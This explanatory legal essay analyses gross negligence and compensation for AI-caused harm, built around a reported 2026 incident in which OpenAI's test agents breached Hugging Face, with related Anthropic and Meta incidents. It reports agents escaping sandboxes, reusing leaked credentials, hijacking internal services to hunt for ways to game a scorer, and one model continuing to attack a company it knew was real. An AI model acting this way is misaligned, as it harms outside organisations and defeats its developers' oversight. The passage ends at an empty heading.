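# Gross Negligence and AI-Caused Harm: Fines, Compensation and Proportionate Penalties

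## What gross negligence means and what it changes

Gross negligence is a degree of fault in the law of accidents, well beyond ordinary carelessness but short of intending harm. It describes how badly a person or company behaved. Separate rules determine the remedies, meaning the payments or court orders that may follow. A company can therefore owe an enormous sum for an ordinary mistake that did a great deal of damage, or owe nothing for gross negligence if nobody suffered a loss and no statute imposes a fine.

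Most of this law belongs to tort, the branch of private law under which people sue over harm that others have caused them. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to damage other people's bodies or property, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI developers owe this duty without any new statute. It is much less settled how courts will apply the duty to AI agents, which Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes as AI systems that run with minimal or no human oversight. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and lawsuits followed.

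### The ladder of fault

Suppose a developer gives its new agent live internet access to test how well it can hack. The agent leaves the practice network, breaks into a stranger's server and wipes a customer database. What the developer owes depends largely on the safeguards it had in place.

A developer could take good precautions and still have an agent escape through a flaw that nobody knew about. The agent might have been able to reach only a short list of approved addresses, with an engineer watching who could cut the connection, and outside testers might have tried and failed to break the setup. Strict liability would still make the developer pay for the harm, however careful it had been. American courts reserve strict liability for a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. Simmons (2009) described the two-part test in the Restatement (Third)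 of Torts, an influential summary of American law: the activity must be uncommon, and it must leave a significant risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The Restatement (Third) dropped an older factor that let an activity's social value count against strict liability. Testing hacking agents on the open internet could plausibly meet both conditions of the test. But van der Merwe and colleagues warned that courts are slow to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and still counted social value among the factors courts consider.

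In another case, an engineer has set up the list of approved addresses wrongly, and alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. This is negligence because a reasonable developer would have checked. The victim can recover compensation for that failure without showing that the activity was abnormally dangerous.

Gross negligence requires much worse conduct. An example would be a developer that, without anyone at the company giving the matter any thought, connects the agent to the open internet with no address list, no monitoring and no way to switch it off, when its competitors routinely use all three safeguards.

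If somebody did consider the risk, the developer may have been reckless. For example, an engineer might report that the same agent escaped from last month's test, and a manager might read the report but run the test again without a fix because the launch date is close. The manager then knows that the safeguards are missing. The Restatement defines recklessness as conscious disregard of a substantial risk of serious harm, though Rapp found in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never interpreted the parts of that definition consistently.

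Intent is the most serious level of fault. If a developer tells an agent to wipe a rival's database, the quality of the safeguards no longer matters. The Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* calls this malice, defined as a specific intent to cause substantial injury or harm.

The database is lost in all five versions. Only the developer's conduct and state of mind differ, and these are hard for an outsider to prove. Geistfeld reported in June 2026 that many tort scholars think negligence will ordinarily be infeasible to prove because AI decision-making is opaque. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, still defends negligence as the main basis of liability, but proposes that when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.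 Wiping a stranger's server would surely qualify. The proposal would help less with a claim of gross negligence, because the jury would still need some evidence of how far the developer fell below reasonable care.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left 21 hours before she broke loose and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

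B < P × L

The accident happened in wartime, when the January days were short and tugs were constantly moving barges in a crowded harbour. Hand expressly limited his ruling to those circumstances, in which he thought it fair to require an attendant aboard during daylight working hours unless the attendant had some excuse. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking itself.

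To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each test of the agent carries a 2% chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000. A properly configured address list and an engineer on watch would cost $30,000 and cut the chance to 0.5%. That reduction is worth $75,000, so a reasonable developer would pay for both. Moving the test to a physically isolated network would cost another $400,000 and cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.1%. This would reduce the expected loss by only another $20,000, so the developer is not negligent for declining. But if the agent could release a worm that did $500 million of damage, the same reduction would be worth $2 million, and the same legal standard would require the isolated network.

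Hand put no figures into the formula, and courts seldom have good ones. Another objection, from Perry (2024), is that the traditional calculation leaves out the costs a precaution imposes on third parties. In Perry's example, slowing a bus costs $50 and spares pedestrians $500 of risk, so the driver should slow down. But if the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, the delay also costs their patients $480. The full cost is then $530, and slowing down does more harm than good. An AI developer could similarly argue that delaying a security test delays repairs to widely used software. Ramakrishnan credits negligence with being more sensitive than the alternatives to benefits to third parties, so this dispute is partly about how well courts already take those benefits into account.

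The formula separates careful conduct from careless conduct, but it sets no threshold for gross negligence, and no court has fixed a ratio. The gap between what a precaution costs and what its protection is worth still gives a rough sense of how serious the negligence was. A developer that skips $75,000 worth of protection to save $30,000 has made a bad decision, but skipping it to save ten minutes of an engineer's time looks much worse. English judges reason in roughly this way when they consider how obvious a risk was, how easily the defendant could have reduced it and how serious the consequences would be.

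### Definitions in California, Texas and England

Californian courts usually define gross negligence as either a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards of behaviour. The California Supreme Court used this definition in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007). Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy, drowned at a city summer camp after the counsellor assigned to watch her looked away for no more than 15 seconds. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". The judges held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, so they had to define the term.

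Neither alternative mentions what the defendant knew. A developer with any sandbox at all has taken scant care, so a victim would have to show an extreme departure. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), the model instruction for juries, gathers guidance from cases about liability waivers. Actively concealing a known risk could amount to gross negligence, as could an extreme departure from an industry standard or a manufacturer's safety directions. Merely failing to guard against a dangerous condition, or to warn of it, typically does not. These cases mostly concern sports and gyms, so they are a loose guide to software. The Judicial Council also quotes the torts scholar William Prosser, who reported in 1941 that many courts found the term "devoid of all real content".

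Texas law is narrower. The Texas Legislature requires an act or omission that meets both parts of a test:

- Viewed objectively from the defendant's position at the time, it involved an extreme degree of risk, considering the probability and magnitude of the potential harm.
- The defendant had "actual, subjective awareness of the risk involved" and went ahead with conscious indifference to the rights, safety or welfare of others.

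The objective part uses Hand's P and L again, but with a much higher threshold. A remote risk of terrible harm may not meet it. HPY Law's *Texas Supreme Court Confirms Probability of Harm as Necessary Element* (2019) describes a case in which a teenage driver challenged a jury's finding of gross negligence on this ground. The awareness part makes gross negligence in Texas very close to recklessness. Some other states equate the two, as the California Supreme Court acknowledged in a footnote.

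If a developer's staff never considered that the agent might get out, a California jury could therefore find gross negligence, but a Texas jury could not unless it concluded that somebody did know of the risk. Ramakrishnan worries that tort liability in general discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A test of actual awareness seems likely to make that worse, since a company that never investigates leaves little proof of what it knew. The incentive not to investigate is limited, though, because a company that looks for risks and deals seriously with what it finds is hardly showing conscious indifference.

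English law has no separate tort of gross negligence, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The slippery concept of gross negligence* explains. A judge remarked in 1866 that gross negligence was ordinary negligence "with a vituperative epithet". The Privy Council, a London court that hears final appeals from several British territories, quoted that remark with approval in a 2011 case about trustees in Guernsey. It also quoted with approval the view that the difference is "merely one of degree", but accepted that English law sometimes uses the concept. For instance, someone who looks after another person's goods for free is liable only for gross negligence, and a grossly negligent act that kills can be manslaughter.

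English judges do give "gross negligence" a meaning when it appears in commercial contracts. A High Court judgment of March 2025, listed in vLex's *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v JP Morgan Chase NA*, repeats a test from that 2022 banking dispute, which requires the defendant to have gone "beyond bad mistakes" to very serious ones. The defendant need not have been aware of the risk, because serious disregard of an obvious risk is enough. Whether a developer who never thought about the danger of escape was grossly negligent would therefore depend on whether that danger was obvious.

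### Who receives the money, and on what proof

Three kinds of payment can follow from the same incident. Compensatory damages cover the victim's proven loss. Punitive damages, which the Texas code calls exemplary damages, are an additional amount meant to punish. A civil penalty is a fine under a non-criminal statute. The table shows the usual American rules, with Texas as the example for punitive damages.

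| Payment | Who receives it | What the claimant must prove | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | The victim | A loss, and that the defendant's negligence caused it (under strict liability, no fault) | More likely than not |
| Punitive damages | The victim | More than a token loss, resulting from fraud, malice or gross negligence | Clear and convincing evidence, and a unanimous jury |
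| Civil penalty | The state | A breach of the statute, usually without any victim's loss | Ordinarily more likely than not, unless the statute provides otherwise |

Compensation is based on the loss, so it does not rise with the degree of fault. If restoring the wiped database costs $2 million, a careless developer and a grossly negligent one both owe $2 million for it. Anything more that the grossly negligent developer owes must be required by another rule.

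The difference between the standards of proof can decide a case. In Texas, clear and convincing evidence must produce "a firm belief or conviction" in the jurors' minds. If jurors are sure that the safeguards were inadequate but think it only about 60% likely that any manager knew the agent could escape, the victim is entitled to compensation but not punitive damages. Under the ordinary standard, 60% would have been enough for both. California applies the ordinary standard when a victim needs to prove gross negligence to get around a signed release.

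### What a finding of gross negligence unlocks

In California a victim cannot normally sue for gross negligence as such. The Judicial Council notes that no distinct claim exists without a statute behind it, so the victim pleads ordinary negligence and adds that the conduct was extreme. The finding matters because other rules depend on it:

- Punitive damages become available in Texas and in other states that accept gross negligence as sufficient fault.
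- A contract term that releases the defendant from liability, or caps what it owes, may fail.
- Some legal immunities fall away. California protects nurses, doctors and firefighters who give emergency care in good faith, for example, but not if they are grossly negligent.
- The maximum civil penalty can go up, as it does for oil spills under US federal law.
- If someone dies, an English prosecutor can bring a charge of manslaughter.

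## Whether weak containment of AI agents is grossly negligent

Containment means the technical and organisational limits that keep an AI agent within the systems its developer allows it to use. OpenAI's containment failed in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI was negligent. The case for gross negligence is weaker and depends mostly on the company's decision to restart its tests on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, and neither of the two lawsuits discussed below has gone to trial.

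### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to exploit software weaknesses to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an experimental model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part.

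No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They escaped the sandbox, found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to get further into those systems.

OpenAI let outside researchers Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' behaviour on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 that went on to attack Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could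 already produce correct flags, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits its AI-assisted monitoring with the detection. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events, each an individual action in a single campaign. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the public models it hosts. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later established that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

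The question of fault depends largely on what happened inside OpenAI during the preceding weeks. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs set up a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of both |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to an internal service | An alert led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
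| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the service offline | Responders found that agents had taken it over, shut it down and made repairs |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, then broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI stopped the test, linked its agents to Hugging Face's intrusion and disclosed this publicly |

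### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three intrusions into real organisations. An outside testing company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

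In the most serious case, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the system was real in all four runs but never stopped for that reason. Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A third, experimental model broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

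The review missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces it to tests built by the same partner. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported less serious cases, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but considered the real-world impact minimal.

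Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had also hacked another organisation (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Meta blamed its evaluation partner for the model's internet access, according to Moon (2026) in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* identifies that partner as Irregular.

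The Anthropic intrusions look like ordinary negligence. Nobody checked properly whether a hacking agent could reach the internet, a mistake much like that of the engineer in the earlier example who sets up a list of approved addresses wrongly. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every internet connection beforehand and watching the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says neither company knew about the open connection. To show gross negligence, a victim would probably need evidence that somebody had raised the problem earlier, and neither company has published any. Meta's public account is too brief to support much of a judgement.

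### Duty and foreseeability

OpenAI owed outsiders the general duty of reasonable care that van der Merwe and colleagues described. That duty is the same however serious the breach, so it does not help to separate negligence from gross negligence. A victim whose loss is purely financial could still have difficulty establishing the duty, since courts are slower to recognise a duty to prevent that kind of loss. Hugging Face put no figure on its losses in its July disclosure.

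OpenAI can argue that the escape was unforeseeable because it had tested the sandbox and its agents got out through weaknesses nobody knew about. But a plaintiff usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and OpenAI built the sandbox because a hacking agent might otherwise reach outside systems. ExploitGym rewards agents for breaking into software, so a reasonable developer would expect some of them to try to break into the software around them. That makes the harm foreseeable enough for ordinary negligence.

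A plaintiff alleging gross negligence would want to show that an escape looked likely at the time. The plaintiff could cite the events of May, when agents reached the internet and, in separate training runs, used exposed Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew about those credentials before the attack.

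Incidents elsewhere are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only those known before July bear on what OpenAI should have expected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody could have learned from Anthropic's January intrusion by July, for instance, because Anthropic did not find it until August.

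### What the missing precautions would have cost

Hand's formula compares the cost of each precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The most obvious precaution OpenAI omitted was monitoring. It already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious plans. The company used this software to monitor many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

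OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident with these behaviours in mind, so the version available in early July might have done worse than that finding suggests. But a monitor that only watches would not have distorted the test results, so the cost was mainly computing power and somebody to answer the alerts. OpenAI has not published a figure, but it is hard to see how the cost could have exceeded the benefit when it was testing the agents specifically for hacking ability.

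Other precautions are harder to judge:

- **Safer instructions.** The agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its public ChatGPT product. These cost almost nothing to add, but they might also have changed what the test measured.
- **A way to give up.** The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, or rewarding agents for reporting that a task was impossible, looks cheap. OpenAI worked out the connection only afterwards.
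- **Stronger isolation.** OpenAI says its security work since July has required substantial engineering effort and delayed its research at significant cost. Failing to do all of this in advance is less clearly careless.

California law generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to make repairs. A plaintiff there could not simply present OpenAI's later improvements as proof. The monitoring software is more useful to a plaintiff because OpenAI had it before the attack.

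A plaintiff could argue that leaving the tool switched off was grossly negligent because OpenAI used it on much less dangerous work but not where the risk was greatest. OpenAI would reply that it had a sandbox, network restrictions and a separate security alarm, so the plaintiff would have to prove an extreme departure from ordinary standards.

### Whether common practice is an excuse

OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit with a statement complaining that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI labs have found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If OpenAI meant this as a defence to negligence, the law gives it limited weight.

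Hand dealt with this kind of argument in 1932, in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs without working radios to receive weather reports had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

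Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can still find that a whole industry was careless. Following common practice should help a defendant more against a claim of gross negligence than against one of ordinary negligence. The Judicial Council's examples of gross negligence include an extreme departure from an industry standard, which is difficult to prove if competitors were behaving in much the same way.

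Some of OpenAI's practices were normal. Anthropic describes testing without the usual cyber safeguards as standard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says this was standard practice there at the time but no longer is. In nine of 43 runs at the institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's sandbox was stricter in that it had no direct internet access.

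The industry standard is otherwise hard to establish. Anthropic and Meta both relied on Irregular, so their incidents may reflect one contractor's mistakes more than a general practice. Security advisers interviewed for IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. Without a settled standard, a plaintiff will struggle to show an extreme departure from one.

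The argument from common practice helps OpenAI least on the restart, because none of the other developers' disclosures describes restarting a test after agents had taken over part of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) supports a broader version of OpenAI's point. It reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. If so, an escape does not prove that the developer was careless. But a developer that knows its sandbox may fail has more reason to watch its agents and stop them quickly.

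### Warnings, knowledge and response

The warnings are the best evidence of gross negligence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using an internal service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff let the test continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained full control of the service. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and reported one of them to the supplier. It restarted testing on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

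Hand's formula helps to show why the restart looks worse than the original design. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escape would cost outsiders $20 million, and that another week of security checks would cost $1 million and halve the chance of an escape. If the chance without the checks is 1%, they prevent $100,000 in expected losses and are not worth making. After agents have taken over the same service, a 25% chance may be more realistic. The checks then prevent $2.5 million in expected losses, so skipping them is negligent.

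Whether the restart was grossly negligent depends partly on what the people who approved it knew. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board's existence or significance in early July, even though responders had identified it on 27 June. This may not help the company much under California's definition, since a jury could treat the failure to pass on such a warning as part of the extreme departure. Texas requires actual awareness of the risk, and its courts generally look for that awareness in someone fairly senior. The repairs also count against conscious indifference, because they show that OpenAI took the problem seriously, even if the company underestimated it.

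The most important missing evidence is the record of who approved the restart and what they had read. OpenAI's conduct would be close to recklessness if a manager saw the June findings and went ahead to avoid a delay, but it would look more like a bad mistake if the manager believed that the repairs had solved the problem. Wijk and colleagues cannot settle this because they did not investigate OpenAI's response or verify the company's own report.

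The speed of the response is evidence both for and against gross negligence. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. That suggests poor monitoring, but also that nobody involved suspected OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day it found the connection. Anthropic took much longer to notice its intrusions, the earliest of which went undetected for about seven months, but it notified Irregular and began contacting the first three victims within four days of starting its review.

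On this evidence, a California jury could reasonably find gross negligence in the restart, though ordinary negligence seems more likely. A Texas jury would need proof of awareness that is not yet public. An English court applying a contract term would ask whether the danger of another escape was obvious by 7 July, and there is a good argument that it was.

### How the two lawsuits plead fault

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Rijo (2026) stressed that all of these allegations were unproven in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control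 of AI agents*.

Knowing that a model is dangerous is different from knowing that its containment is inadequate. People who store explosives know that they are dangerous, but are reckless only if they also know that the storage is unsafe and carry on regardless. The state also makes the more serious allegation that OpenAI pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. Elsewhere it alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape. Ignoring a sign and missing it are quite different levels of fault, because a company can ignore a sign only if somebody noticed it.

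The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Rijo, the state says the company had made only 27 of these incidents public. Rijo also notes that the Attorney General's press release refers to at least 80 "cyber incidents", while the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. The dates will be crucial, because eighty losses of control that OpenAI knew about before July would be powerful evidence of conscious disregard, but incidents it discovered in a later review would show much less. The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide the details. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

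California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties and court orders. Neither claim requires proof of gross negligence, so the state could win without a court deciding how serious OpenAI's fault was.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, had filed its own suit on 29 September, seeking an injunction. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means suspecting something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to disable cyber safeguards and to set its agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

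LASST's allegation goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI's responders investigated the June and July alerts, which is hard to reconcile with deliberately avoiding the truth. Nothing published so far shows that anyone there knew about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His view counts against malice, but a company can be reckless or grossly negligent without malice.

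### The defence that the AI acted on its own

OpenAI has described its agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46.

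AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing that the agent's own decision to attack broke the chain of causation between the developer's carelessness and the victim's loss. Without this rule, if OpenAI had negligently left a test unmonitored and an agent then chose to break into a hospital's network, the company could have tried to blame the agent's choice. Defendants sometimes make a similar argument about a criminal who took advantage of their carelessness.

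The law does not make developers strictly liable, so a victim who sues for negligence has to prove a loss, a failure to take reasonable care, and a causal link between the two. For example, Hugging Face would have to show that monitoring would probably have stopped the agents in time. OpenAI could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, or that others share the blame, such as the users who exposed their credentials. Anthropic and Meta could similarly argue that Irregular shares the blame.

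AB 316 also leaves open whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's. During the attack, one OpenAI agent wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. If a manager had written the same words, they would be strong evidence of recklessness. If a court attributed the agent's reasoning to OpenAI, gross negligence would be far easier to prove, even in Texas.

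## Compensation for people and companies harmed by AI

Courts award compensatory damages to put victims in the position they would have been in without the accident. A victim must prove that the developer was negligent, that the victim suffered a kind of loss the law compensates, and that the developer's negligence caused that loss. Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but if it did, it would find some of these points surprisingly hard to prove.

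### Who can sue, and for what

The obvious claimant is the company whose systems the agent broke into. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds the company's workers, customers whose data the agent exposed, and shareholders if the breach lowered the company's value. The July incident also affected bystanders. OpenAI (2026) found that its agents had used exposed login details to enter one account on each of four other services, relaying traffic through one and storing data in another.

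The California Civil Code's *Damages For Wrongs* (2010) sets the basic measure of damages as the amount that will compensate for "all the detriment proximately caused" by the wrong. "Proximately" excludes losses too remotely connected to the wrong. An injured person can claim medical bills, lost earnings and a sum for pain. If an AI agent wiped a company's database, the company would want to recover the cost of investigating the incident and restoring the database, plus the profits it lost while its service was down.

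The company's claim is much weaker than the injured person's. Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally refuse to compensate for negligence that costs somebody money without injuring them or damaging their property. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for months and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost customers but could not recover the lost profits. The court saw no sensible place to draw the line if it allowed such claims, since the businesses' own suppliers had lost money too. Courts make an exception for some special relationships, such as the one between a building contractor and a restaurant that has to close while the contractor works on its premises.

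Hugging Face has a stronger claim than those businesses because the agents entered its own servers. But they broke nothing physical, and American courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. An older tort, trespass to chattels, protects movable property from interference, but it has a similar limit. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails were not a trespass because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time Intel's staff spent dealing with the emails did not count. Running hostile code on 41 production servers is a more serious interference, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines. A customer that lost a day's work because Hugging Face was busy with repairs would be in much the same position as the businesses near the gas leak.

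### Response costs under the hacking statutes

Two statutes offer a way around the economic loss rule because they list the costs a hacking victim can recover. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and Related Activity in Connection with Computers*. Its definition of loss covers any reasonable cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost because service was interrupted. A claim usually requires at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which a serious intrusion easily exceeds. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) allows a similar claim, expressly covers the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything, and lets the court award lawyers' fees.

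Hugging Face listed its main response measures in its July disclosure. Most of them fit these definitions well.

| Hugging Face's response | Likely to be recoverable? |
|---|---|
| Analysing the attack log and working with outside forensic specialists | Yes, as response and damage assessment |
| Checking that its container images and published packages were clean | Yes, and California's statute names this kind of cost |
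| Rebuilding compromised servers and replacing stolen credentials | Yes, as restoration |
| Replacing other credentials as a precaution | Probably, if the precaution was reasonable |
| Adding stricter access controls and faster alerts | Doubtful, because these improve the system beyond its earlier condition |

Hugging Face has not published a total. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 50 employees each spent four weeks on the response at $5,000 a week, the specialists charged $2 million, and rebuilding cost another $1 million. The claim would be worth $4 million.

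OpenAI would owe this money only if it had broken one of the statutes. The federal law requires intentional access without authorisation, and California's requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, although it also covers someone who knowingly causes a computer to be accessed. OpenAI's staff put the agents in a sandbox, and no public evidence shows that the staff knew of the intrusion at the time.

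Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see a possible solution in the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage. They argue that running a hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But the offence still requires the access itself to be intentional. They cite a 1991 decision in which a federal appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction over a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers. They also cite a 2021 decision in which another court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car by accident. These precedents do not remove the difficulty, because Morris and Porsche both meant to reach other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had built a sandbox to keep its agents away from them.

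Another question is who "accessed" Hugging Face. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes an August appeal ruling on Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. The judges thought the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the agent's traffic passed through the user's own machine. They left open whether the answer would differ for more autonomous agents. No customer stood between OpenAI and Hugging Face, so it is easier to say that OpenAI did the accessing, but that doesn't make the access intentional.

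Hugging Face's lawyers could argue wilful blindness. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) suggests this doctrine may matter when a company gives a capable agent a broad goal and avoids asking how the agent pursues it. Disabled safeguards and ignored warnings would strengthen the argument, but it has the same problem as LASST's allegation, which is that OpenAI's responders did investigate the alerts.

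Another approach is to treat the agents like employees. *Civil Liability Under the CFAA*, a chapter of a legal treatise, notes that an employer can be liable for hacking that an employee does within the scope of the job. A court would have to extend that principle to software, and the Perplexity ruling weighs against doing so because the judges read "whoever" in the statute as referring to a person. Cohen and colleagues report that, as of August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

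Britain has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. As Stanciuc reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks that an agent could do things a person would be prosecuted for, and that existing law could leave nobody liable. Weil's claim goes too far if it covers compensation, because a negligence claim doesn't require intent. But a company that sues for negligence faces the economic loss rule again.

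### Causation and shared blame

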